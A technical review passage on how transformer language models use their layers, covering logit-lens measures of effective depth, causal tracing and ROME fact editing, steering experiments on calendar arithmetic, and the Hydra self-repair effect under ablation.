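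"Adjusts" covers a good deal, however. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to locate the point at which models switch from computing to refining, and called it the effective depth. They defined it in three ways:

- the layer at which writes stop pointing partly against the stream, which erases some of what is there, and start pointing along it;
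- the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum;
- the layer at which the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%.

Their results for instruction-following Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, as a share of total depth, were:

| Model | Layers | Direction of writes | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
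| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the share stays roughly constant as models grow, so a larger model has more layers on both sides of the switch. The choice of definition affects this share far more than model size does. By the third definition, even a 64-layer model has, on average, fewer than two of its final top five tokens in place until the last few layers. The logit lens itself may cause part of this lateness, because it reads intermediate states that the network has not yet prepared for the final output step. Hu and colleagues also warn that their measures are somewhat unstable. By the KL measure, one model had an effective depth of 1 layer on GSM8K but 20 and 24 layers on two other tasks.

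The last layers can spread predictions out as well as sharpen them. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens on stories that end by asking how two members of a family are related. In every model they tested, the lens gave a high probability to words such as "aunt" and "grandson" from about two-thirds of the depth onwards. In almost all of them, that probability then dipped in the final layers, and the predictions became more spread out. Lad and colleagues, by contrast, found that late layers concentrate predictions. Curth and colleagues suggest that the final layers may correct overconfidence.

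### Freezing earlier tokens halfway up

Skipping one layer at a time could miss contributions that several late layers share. An earlier study, *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024), removed all the late layers' contributions at once, though only from tokens before the current one. It froze the states of those tokens at some layer $k$, and the layers above $k$ read the frozen states whenever they attended to them. The current token was processed as usual. In a residual network, freezing a token's state at layer $k$ is the same as removing everything the layers above $k$ add to it.

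They also tried a harsher change, in which they replaced the earlier tokens' states at layer $k$ with random vectors of the same length, or shuffled the numbers within each state. Freezing leaves everything the first $k$ layers found out about a token available to later layers, but noise destroys it. Neither experiment involved retraining. These are the approximate layers, out of 32, from which each change left accuracy at its normal level:

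| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a country's capital | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B | 15 | 20–25 |
| Adding and subtracting single digits | Llemma-7B | 16 | Last 10% of layers |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | Llama-2-7B | 20 | 25–27 |
| | Yi-6B | 25 | Never fully |
| | Mistral-7B | 30 | Never fully |

For capitals and arithmetic, the current token did not need anything the top half of the network computed at earlier tokens. In arithmetic, Llemma's upper layers still needed information about the digits, but the version from layer 16 was enough, so late layers may keep using information from earlier tokens long after those tokens need no more processing. Mistral was an exception on SQuAD, where it needed nearly all its layers at the earlier tokens, possibly because finding an answer in a passage takes more processing of the earlier text than recalling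 a capital does.

In another test, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked models for the capital of Italy and replaced the state of "Italy" at one layer with the state of "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the switch came at an early enough layer. If it came in the top third of the network, they still answered "Rome", because the current token's state already contained the information required for the answer.

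On most tasks, removing the attention sublayers from the upper part of the network had about the same effect as shuffling. On arithmetic, removing them reduced accuracy to chance wherever the removal began, even though noise in the last few layers did no harm. The two changes differ because removing an attention sublayer also removes what it writes based on the current token's own state.

### Do harder questions use more layers?

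A model with spare late layers might save them for difficult questions. To test this, Csordás and colleagues reduced the effects of all layers to one number, the depth score:

$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l \cdot \frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

Here $e_l$ is the importance of layer $l$, measured by its effect on later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. If a four-layer network had importances of 3, 1, 1 and 0, its score would be $(3 + 2 + 3)/5 = 1.6$. A model that relied more on its late layers would have a higher score.

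They calculated the score on 20 questions at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 questions for each number of hops (steps in a chain of facts) in MQuAKE. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of hops. Hu and colleagues also found no consistent increase in effective depth from commonsense questions through school mathematics to AIME, a contest for strong high-school students. Effective depth didn't increase in models trained to write long chains of reasoning either, so their better results probably come from writing more tokens rather than from deeper computation at each one.

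The null result is weaker than it looks because the depth score counts only effects on later tokens, while most of the effect of the network's second half is on the current token. If a hard question made the late layers do more for the token being predicted, the score would not include that increase. Another problem, according to Curth and colleagues, is that both studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer. A written solution to a hard problem contains many easy tokens, such as the word "equals" or the second half of a name.

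They therefore built a test in which the whole answer is one token. Each story is a chain of 2 to 10 family relations with no distracting details. For example, the model reads "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth" and has to complete a sentence saying what Elizabeth is to Michael. They generated 100 stories of each length. In the larger models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every length, even though final accuracy differed, so the earlier rise in the larger models was not simply because short chains are easier.

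Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence, and the models had low accuracy on the longer stories. The pattern was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task, especially when the fine-tuning was not constrained to preserve the models' general ability to write text. Transformers can evidently learn to use more layers for harder cases, but they seem to learn this only slightly from ordinary training on text.

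Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one doesn't. They trained a separate linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) to every layer of Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) and checked how well each map predicted the larger model's states. The best matches were between layers at the same share of total depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. If it had used its 20 extra layers for something new, the smaller model's states should have failed to predict the states in those layers. The researchers tested only this pair because training the maps took 80 days of processor time. Extra depth still seems to help, since among 132 models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones scored higher even after accounting for layer width.

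### Why late writes are small compared with the stream

Csordás and colleagues found that in the second half of the Llama models, sublayer outputs become much smaller relative to the residual stream they are added to. This is partly because the models' Pre-LN design rescales each sublayer's input but not the stream itself. Layer 65 therefore receives an input about the same size as layer 5's. If their outputs are also about the same size, layer 65 adds its output to a much longer vector.

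Suppose that every write has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, and ignore the input vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of the stream after $n$ layers is

$$\|h\| = \sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{n}$$

The next write is then $1/\sqrt{n}$ the size of the stream, which is a half after 4 layers and an eighth after 64, even though every layer in this example writes the same amount.

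The same assumptions, with one more, predict how much skipping a layer changes the layers after it. Let each layer's write change by the same proportion as its input, in a new direction. Skipping layer $s$ removes a vector of length 1 from a stream of length $\sqrt{s}$, so the next layer's write changes by $1/\sqrt{s}$. That adds to the disturbance, but the stream grows in the same proportion, and every later write changes by $1/\sqrt{s}$ as well:

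| Layer skipped | 4 | 20 | 40 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in every later write | 50% | 22% | 16% | 12.5% |

If we used these changes as the importances, an 80-layer network would have a depth score of about 29, compared with about 40 if all layers counted equally. A low depth score alone is therefore not evidence that a model wastes its late layers. Comparing the scores of models with the same design and number of layers is more informative.

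However, Csordás and colleagues observed that the relative size of the writes drops sharply near the midpoint of the Llama models, which the growth of the stream doesn't explain. In the calculation, most of the decline happens in the first 20 layers, and there is no sharp drop in the middle. The models also learn to change the direction of their writes, which in the second half tend to point along the stream rather than at right angles to it. This lengthens the stream faster and makes the next writes relatively smaller still.

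Late layers also have fewer layers after them through which to influence later tokens. This explains why layer 79 of 80 has little effect on later tokens. It does not explain well why the difference between the halves already begins near the middle, since layer 39 has 41 attention sublayers above it and layer 42 has 38.

The final layers turn the state more than the trend predicts. If only the length of the stream mattered, the last layer would turn the state least. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured how far each layer turns the state in models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and found a large jump at or just before the last layer. On their scale, the jump grew from 1.1 to 10.0 in Pythia 12B between the first fifth of training and the end, and from 4.9 to 10.3 in OLMo 7B. When they penalized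 such jumps during training, the middle layers did more and the models scored better on standard tests.

### How training changes the use of depth

Protein language models, transformers that read sequences of amino acids instead of words, show how much the pattern can vary with training. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) repeated the skipping experiment on 26 of these models from seven families. Many of them learn by filling in hidden amino acids and use context from both sides, so the later-token measurement doesn't apply to them. The researchers instead hid 15% of each sequence, skipped a layer at some randomly chosen positions, and measured the change at hidden positions where they hadn't skipped it.

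Late layers again had little effect on other positions in most families, and the pattern was usually stronger in larger models. In the widely used ESM2 family, it was visible at 35 million parameters and clear at 150 million. At 15 billion, much of the second half of the network could be skipped with little effect on the remaining layers.

The models that fill in hidden amino acids had a second weak region among their early layers. Early layers have the most layers after them and write to the shortest stream, so neither built-in cause can explain this weakness. In one of these models, ESM3, the early region was the weaker of the two. Conzelmann and colleagues found something similar in LLaDA, a text model that also learns by filling in hidden tokens, so this kind of training may make early layers less influential. Siji and colleagues propose, but did not test, that the early layers first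 work on each position separately and that their results matter to other positions only later. Another exception was ProGen3, which predicts one amino acid after another but uses only part of its weights for each. Its late layers were also weak, but they did not become weaker as the model grew.

What a text model has to predict can also affect how many of its layers it uses. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic questions. Those that had to predict only the answers used more of their layers than those that also had to predict the questions, which are largely unpredictable. Predicting only the answers had no such effect when they fine-tuned an existing Llama model, so patterns of layer use learned in the original training may be hard to undo.

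The cleanest evidence that training matters comes from models that differ only in how they were trained. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) compares models with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers, all trained on 400 billion tokens. One was trained in the normal way. The others started with 4 layers and grew during training by repeatedly inserting a copy of four middle layers, which then trained separately. The existing method, MIDAS, copies a fixed block, while the paper's own variant, LIDAS, copies the layers around the exact centre.

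The grown models had higher depth scores on both MATH and MQuAKE. On a task that involves tracking the values of variables, the normal model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. Kapl and colleagues read the answers at intermediate layers with a tuned lens, which trains a small adapter for each layer, so the late improvement is less likely to come from a mismatch between the intermediate states and the output step. The models have the same architecture and number of layers, so the difference must come from how they were trained.

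Kapl and colleagues also tested LN-Scaling, a method proposed in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) that shrinks the normalised inputs of deeper layers so that the stream grows less. It lowered the depth score, and the model reached its best accuracy at an earlier layer than the normal model did. Controlling the length of the stream is evidently not enough to make late layers influence later tokens.

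Nor does a higher depth score guarantee better reasoning. These are the scores of the four models, before any extra training on mathematics:

| | Mathematics word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LN-Scaling | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 18.6% | 47.3% |

Both grown models did better than the normal one on both kinds of task, with about the same loss on ordinary text. But the LN-Scaling model, which had the lowest depth score, did better than MIDAS on the simple reasoning tasks. Growing a model could also improve its reasoning for reasons unrelated to its late layers. For example, the inserted copies make the model more likely to repeat similar operations at several depths, and Kapl and colleagues found that swapping blocks of four layers in the middle of the grown models reduced accuracy relatively little.

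## Changing the internal state of a single token

In one kind of activation patching, researchers overwrite the state of a single token at one depth, without altering the layers themselves, and check whether the answer changes. Skipping a layer, by contrast, usually affects many tokens at once. With patching, the same layer can appear decisive at one token and irrelevant at another. Overwriting the state of a word in the question tends to change the answer when done in the early and middle layers, while overwriting the state of the token where the model gives its answer tends to change it when done in the late layers.

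### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

An influential early experiment of this kind looked for the place where a language model recalls facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave GPT-2 XL (48 layers) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs:

- In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save the state of every token at every layer.
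- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, here those of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about.
- In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean state at one token and one layer. The later layers then run as usual.

Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. For the state $h_i^{(l)}$ of token $i$ at layer $l$, the two effects are

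$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

These names describe the subject's influence, not a layer's. The total effect (TE) is everything the model loses because of the noise, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much of that loss can be recovered by restoring a single clean state.

Averaged over 1,000 facts that the model knew, the probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss, with the peak at layer 15 (counting from zero), about a third of the way through the network. (An appendix gives the restored probability at this peak as 15.0%, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points.) When Meng and colleagues used the best layer for each fact, the average gain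 at this token was 11 points, so the peak must lie at different depths for different facts.

Meng and colleagues call this the early site. They also found a late site, at the last token of the prompt in the last layers. This did not surprise them, because the model's answer is computed from that token's final state, so restoring that state must recover the whole loss.

A state contains everything that earlier layers have written, so a peak at layer 15 doesn't mean that layer 15 itself does much. To separate the sublayers, Meng and colleagues restored only their writes. Restoring the write of one attention or MLP sublayer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time:

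| What they restored | At which token | Centre of the peak | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole state | Last of the subject | Layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP writes | Last of the subject | Layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention writes | Last of the prompt | Layer 32 | 8.0 points |

Restoring the attention writes at the last token of the subject recovered only 1.6 points. In another test, Meng and colleagues restored a state but held the MLP writes at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states from the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring those from higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention writes at their corrupted values did not produce this difference. A clean early state evidently helps because the next MLP sublayers use it.

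From this they proposed that MLP sublayers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers then carries those facts to the end of the prompt. GPT-J (28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (44 layers) had the same two sites, although attention in the first layers seemed to matter more there. The last subject token was not always the decisive one. For "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows", and the model could place the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo without relying on "Electric".

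### How a single copy produces two sites

A small invented model shows how to interpret these depths. It has four layers and two tokens, a subject and a final token. The subject's state is a number $x$, the final token's state starts at 0, and the output is the final token's state after layer 4. Layer 3 copies $x$ from the subject to the final token, and the other three layers write nothing. If $x$ is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, restoring one state gives these outputs:

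| State restored after | At the subject | At the final token |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 4 | 0 | 1 |

The model's output depends only on layer 3, and deleting any other layer would not change it. But the model looks dependent on its early layers in the subject column and on its late layers in the other column. This is because the table shows where the information is at each depth, and the switch between the columns shows when it moves.

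In GPT-2 XL, the effect at the subject rises before it falls. It probably rises partly because most names have several tokens. If the researcher restores only the last token of "The Space Needle" before the first layer, attention soon brings in noise from the other tokens. A few layers later, the clean state already contains information about the whole name. A one-token subject would show no such rise, because restoring its state before the first layer would undo the noise completely. The effect then falls, as in the invented model, because the subject's state matters little once attention has carried the fact to the end of the prompt. The fall also fits the skipping experiments in Llama 3.1 70B, in which late layers hardly affected later tokens.

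### Editing facts at other layers

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to edit the fact. Meng and colleagues based their editing method, ROME, on this idea. ROME changes a weight matrix in one MLP sublayer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. The method worked well, which seemed to confirm the tracing results.

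Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two results agree for individual facts. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J and traced each one by restoring the MLP writes of five neighbouring layers at a time. They also edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability $p$ of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

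$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Edits at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects at layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME and a related method edit these facts successfully at layers 4–9.

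Most of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from the last layer, because the average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That leaves little for tracing to explain. The result is better evidence that an edit can succeed at almost any layer than that one layer is clearly best. Still, tracing predicted success no better when Hase and colleagues also scored whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and left similar subjects unaffected. They got the same result with GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and when they located facts by zeroing states instead of restoring them.

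They next tried four variants of the editing task that were more like causal tracing: erasing a fact, strengthening it, pushing the model towards the answer it gave under noise, and training it to give the right answer despite the noise. The last variant has the same input and goal as causal tracing. There, the tracing effect helped to predict success when they edited by ordinary fine-tuning, but it explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

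Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They would find this surprising, because each layer depends on getting the right input from the layers before it, and rearranging layers can badly damage a model. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP sublayers could store any fact, citing evidence that the order of a transformer's layers matters little. Later experiments by Lad and colleagues support this for the middle of the network, where swapping two neighbouring layers did little harm.

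An edit can also be much stronger than a restored state. Causal tracing restores a state that the model itself produced, while ROME searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer, so that value can outweigh what other layers added. ROME's average score was still above 96% at layer 25 of 28, where only three attention sublayers remain to carry a change from the subject to the end of the prompt. The altered weights act at every token, however, so part of the effect may come from changes at other tokens.

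Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing identifies where a model carries information, while editing tests where an intervention can change its answer. They do not reject causal tracing, which showed that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. But a large tracing effect at a layer doesn't show that the fact depends on that layer's weights, nor does a successful edit show that the model stored the fact there. They tested short English prompts on two models of at most 6 billion parameters, so larger models and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

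### Adding months on a calendar

Haim and McNamee (2026) directly compared changes to the question with changes to the answer in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*. They used the prompt "Let's do some calendar math. [INTERVAL] months from [MONTH] is" with twelve intervals and twelve starting months, which gives 144 prompts, each with one right answer. They counted the month with the highest logit as the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 95% of the prompts, Mistral 7B on 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B on 70%.

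An input-side intervention changes a word in the question. To turn January into February at layer $L$, Haim and McNamee averaged the states of the token "January" over all the prompts that contain it, did the same for "February", and took the difference. If $\bar{h}_L(\alpha)$ is the average state for the starting month $\alpha$, the steering vector that turns $\alpha$ into $\alpha'$ is

$$V_L(\alpha, \alpha') = \bar{h}_L(\alpha') - \bar{h}_L(\alpha)$$

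They added it to the state of the month token and let the later layers respond. They changed the interval in the same way.

An output-side intervention changes the final token, "is", from which the model predicts the answer. Here Haim and McNamee grouped the prompts by the model's own answer. To push the model from answer $\gamma$ to answer $\gamma'$, they used the difference between the average final-token states of the two groups:

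$$V_L(\gamma, \gamma') = \mathbb{E}[h_L(\text{final}) \mid \text{answer } \gamma'] - \mathbb{E}[h_L(\text{final}) \mid \text{answer } \gamma]$$

They scored both kinds of intervention by how far the model's preference moved from the old answer to the new one:

$$C(\gamma, \gamma') = \bigl[\text{logit}_{\text{after}}(\gamma') - \text{logit}_{\text{after}}(\gamma)\bigr] - \bigl[\text{logit}_{\text{before}}(\gamma') - \text{logit}_{\text{before}}(\gamma)\bigr]$$

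For example, three months from January is April. Changing January to February should make the answer May. If April's logit is 3 above May's before the change and 2 below it afterwards, the score is 5. If April's logit is still 1 above May's afterwards, the score is 2, even though the answer hasn't changed. A positive score shows that the intervention shifted the logits toward the new answer, but not that the model gave that answer.

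In all three models, changing the starting month had most of its effect over roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the final token had most of its effect over the last third. Months appear in both the question and the answer, so Haim and McNamee also changed the interval, a word like "Three", to rule out this overlap as the cause, and found the same pattern. The pattern also appeared when the models counted days of the week or hours on a clock, and the depth at which the effect shifted to the final token differed by at most 2.5% of the network between the three tasks.

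Part of this pattern follows from how the experiment works. At the start of the network, "is" has the same state in every prompt, because no attention sublayer has yet brought in anything about the month or interval. The output-side vector is therefore zero there and can't change anything. At the end of the network, the model computes its logits from the final token's state alone, so a change to "Three" or "January" can't reach them. Where the switch occurs between the two ends depends instead on when the trained model moves the information and combines it.

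The output-side vector also leaves out information that the final token already has. Each correct answer belongs to twelve prompts, which together use every starting month once and every interval once. If the state of "is" were the sum of one vector for the month and another for the interval, its average over the twelve prompts would be the same for every answer, and the steering vector would again be zero. So if the model answers correctly, an output-side intervention can work only after the model has begun to combine the month with the interval. The final token may therefore matter earlier than this experiment suggests.

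### Changing only the direction or the length

Adding a steering vector usually changes both the direction and the length of a state. Haim and McNamee also tested these two changes separately. In one test, they gave a state the average direction of the target group but kept its original length. In the other, they kept its original direction but gave it the average length of the target group.

| | Changing the month or interval token | Changing the final token |
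|---|---|---|
| Adding the steering vector | Works over the first two-thirds | Works over the last third |
| Direction only | Largely ineffective | Works over the last third |
| Length only | Ineffective | Ineffective |

Changing the state at the final token works because the direction of the final state determines which month gets the highest logit. Haim and McNamee note that a longer vector would multiply all the logits by the same factor, making the prediction more confident without changing the ranking of the months.

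Changing only the length of a token's internal state fails partly because these models use a Pre-LN design, which rescales the state before each sublayer and before the unembedding. Haim and McNamee suspect that this rescaling encourages models to encode predictions in the state's direction.

It is harder to understand why changing only the direction fails at the month and interval tokens. Later sublayers are largely insensitive to length, so a new direction should reach them at these tokens too. The direction-only method may fail because it replaces whatever else the state contains with an average, while adding a vector preserves it. The result therefore doesn't show that direction is unimportant in the early layers.

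Haim and McNamee also tested ordinary text with 1,000 short and 1,000 long passages from Wikipedia. They took the internal state of the token fourth from the end of each passage, then compared the angle between pairs of these states with how much the model's predictions at those tokens differed. The two were unrelated in the early layers, but in the late layers, states that pointed in similar directions tended to come with similar predictions. This late-layer relationship disappeared when they shuffled the words of the passages. The finding extends the late-layer result beyond the calendar examples, but only as a correlation.

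The interventions cover three models of similar size and three closed tasks. Haim and McNamee read only the logits of the twelve months, so they would not have noticed if an intervention had made some other word the most likely next token. They also leave open how far the pattern extends to other tasks and types of training.

### Before the answer appears at the final token

Two other studies show what happens at the final token before the last third of the network. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "what month is six months after August?" in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers, numbered from zero). They used training to find a small part of the final token's state that carries just the starting month, the interval or the answer, then copied only that part, rather than the whole state, from one prompt to another. If the part carries the starting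 month, copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

The interval reached the final token at layer 15. Just before the MLP sublayer of layer 18, copying either the starting month or the interval had the expected result over 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while copying the part that carries the answer worked almost every time. The network evidently does much of the combining of month and interval in this one sublayer, a little over halfway through. This abrupt switch is stronger evidence than the success of the search alone, because the search looks for parts that change the answer.

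The model computes an ordinary sum there. August is month 8, and 8 + 6 = 14. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the state from the sum "6+8=" into a calendar question at layer 18, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the calendar question into a sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The later layers must then turn 14 into February, and they can fail. The model often gets a question like "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63% of the tests on wrongly answered calendar questions, copying the state into a sum gave the correct total. In these cases, the middle layers had done the addition and the error came from the late layers.

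This helps explain why output-side changes work best late in the network. At layer 18 the state represents a number such as 14, and Feucht and colleagues could not reliably detect the model's circular representation of months until layers 22–25. Haim and McNamee's output-side vector, by contrast, comes from prompts grouped by the month the model answers with.

In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used questions in which the model must first work out the interval between two dates. For example, if a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and the same length of time runs from May 13 to some other date, the missing month is July. If the three given months are $A$, $B$ and $C$, the interval is $B - A$ and the answer is $C + (B - A)$, going round the calendar if necessary. They changed only the final token's state, so differences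 in depth here can't come from choosing different tokens.

They split this state, $\phi$, into parts that depend on one month, on two months together, or on all three. The part for $A$ and $B$ is

$$h_{AB} = \mathbb{E}_C[\phi] - \mu - h_A - h_B$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all prompts, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are what each month contributes alone. To see what remains, suppose that $A$ and $B$ could each take only two values, and that one number in the state was 1 when they matched and 0 when they didn't. The average would be 0.5, and knowing only $A$ or only $B$ would leave it at 0.5. The whole difference between a match and a mismatch would be in $h_{AB}$. The three-way term, $h_{ABC}$, is whatever remains after subtracting the average and all the one-month and two-month terms.

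Arora and colleagues subtracted one such term at a time, at one layer, and counted how often the right month was among the model's three most likely next tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, with layers again counted from zero, the results were:

| Term removed from the final token's state | Where removal did the most harm |
|---|---|
| First and second month together | Layers 15–17 |
| All three months together | From about layer 18 onwards |
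| Second and third, or first and third, together | Little harm at any depth |

Even at the final token, the layers that look influential depend on what the researcher changes. Changing the interval works in the middle of the network, while changing the answer works later. Arora and colleagues found the same order when they steered the model towards a different interval or answer instead of removing a term. The order also held in all seven models they tested, from 3 to 24 billion parameters, although the transition was more gradual in the Gemma models.

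Clear structure in a term does not necessarily mean that the term influences the output. The two terms that did little harm both had a clear geometric arrangement, organised by the difference between the two months, yet the model barely used them for this task. Similar arrangements appeared in control prompts that did not require the task's calculation, because the months occurred together.

Keeping only the average state and the three-way term in the later layers made the model more accurate than leaving it intact. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other terms may interfere with the answer in the last few layers. The three-way term depends on the earlier term for the first two months. When they removed that earlier term at layer 15 and let the model continue, the three-way term stayed small at layer 18 and never fully recovered. The middle layers therefore influence the answer through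 what later layers build from the interval, at least in tasks like these, where a few cyclic quantities determine one correct answer.

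## Direct contribution and ablation in Chinchilla 7B

A patched state contains the contributions of every layer before it. Direct logit attribution isolates one layer's contribution by applying the model's final output step only to what that layer added, which gives the amount it adds directly to each logit. McGrath and colleagues compared this method with ablation in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind. The two measures disagreed at most depths, largely because later layers changed what they added when an earlier layer was ablated.

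### Reading a write as a share of a logit

As in the earlier split of the logit, a layer's direct contribution is the dot product of its write with the token's unembedding column, divided by $\sigma$, the size of the full final vector in the normal run. This calculation favours late layers, which must write in the form that the unembedding reads because few or no layers remain to translate their results. An early layer can use any form that later layers have learned to read. Suppose the stream has two numbers, $\sigma$ is 1, and the column for "baseball" is (1, 0). A late layer that writes (3, 0) contributes 3 to the logit. An early layer that writes (0, 3) contributes nothing, even if a later layer reads the second number and turns it into "baseball".

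*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a real case in Qwen and SmolLM3 models, which choose a label after seeing labelled examples in the prompt. Attention heads called readers collect the labels and are the source of the answer, but they contribute little to its logit directly. Copier heads in the last six layers use what the readers collected to write the logit, so direct attribution credits the copiers with the answer.

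The method can also overstate an early component's contribution. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) examines a head in the first layer of a four-layer model. Six heads in the third layer remove about 91% of what it writes. In a sentence about a cupboard, direct attribution suggested that the early head pushed the model towards "bottom" rather than "top" as the next word. But the head's apparent contribution stayed the same when the researchers fed it unrelated text, so it was not using the sentence.

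Large contributions can mostly cancel each other out. In one prediction described in *Through the Looking Glass*, 94% of the total contribution cancelled out, as it would if positive contributions of 53 and negative contributions of 47 left a logit of 6. A large direct contribution therefore doesn't mean that removing it would change the answer much.

### Two measures on 1,209 factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a set of factual statements. One asks for the sport that Honus Wagner plays professionally, and the model should continue with "baseball". They scored the logit of the model's own top token, after subtracting the average logit, and took two measurements for every attention and MLP sublayer:

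- its direct contribution to that logit;
- the change in the logit when they replaced its write with the one it produced on another prompt, averaged over 15 such prompts.

They averaged over multiple replacements because single replacements gave noisy results. They replaced the layer's output only at the final token, which left intact any information that early layers had already passed forward from previous tokens.

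For most prompts and layers, the drop caused by ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. McGrath and colleagues had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on the ablated one. The two measures correlated well only in the late layers.

| Part of the network | Direct contribution | Effect of ablation |
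|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Almost none | Large |
| Middle and fairly late layers | Large in some layers | Usually much smaller than the direct contribution |
| Last layers | The only sizeable effect | Close to the direct contribution |

The first row is as expected for layers that affect the output through other layers. The last row is also unsurprising, since hardly any later layers remain to respond. The middle row needs another explanation.

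### How later layers make up for a missing one

McGrath and colleagues removed one sublayer and recalculated the direct contribution of every sublayer after it. In their examples, removing an attention sublayer such as the one in layer 18 made the attention sublayer in layer 20 contribute much more than usual, while other attention sublayers barely changed. They named this form of self-repair the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

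McGrath and colleagues also found that, in the normal run, late MLP sublayers often lower the logit of the top token, which they call erasure. When an attention sublayer that promotes this token is ablated, these MLP sublayers lower its logit less, which also offsets part of the drop in its logit.

An invented example shows how the two responses combine. An attention sublayer adds 4 to a logit. When it is removed, later sublayers together add 2.8 more than before, and the measured drop is only 1.2:

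| | Normal run | After removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed attention sublayer | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Later attention sublayer | 0.5 | 2.3 | +1.8 |
| Late MLP sublayer | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 1.3 | −1.2 |

The repair here is 2.8 out of 4, or 70%, roughly the share that McGrath and colleagues report for the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B, where the effect was strongest. Repair was incomplete, on average, for every attention sublayer after layer 13. The size of the removed contribution best predicted the later layers' response at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variation. Later attention sublayers contributed more of the repair after early removals, while at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP sublayers lowering the logit less than they did before the removal.

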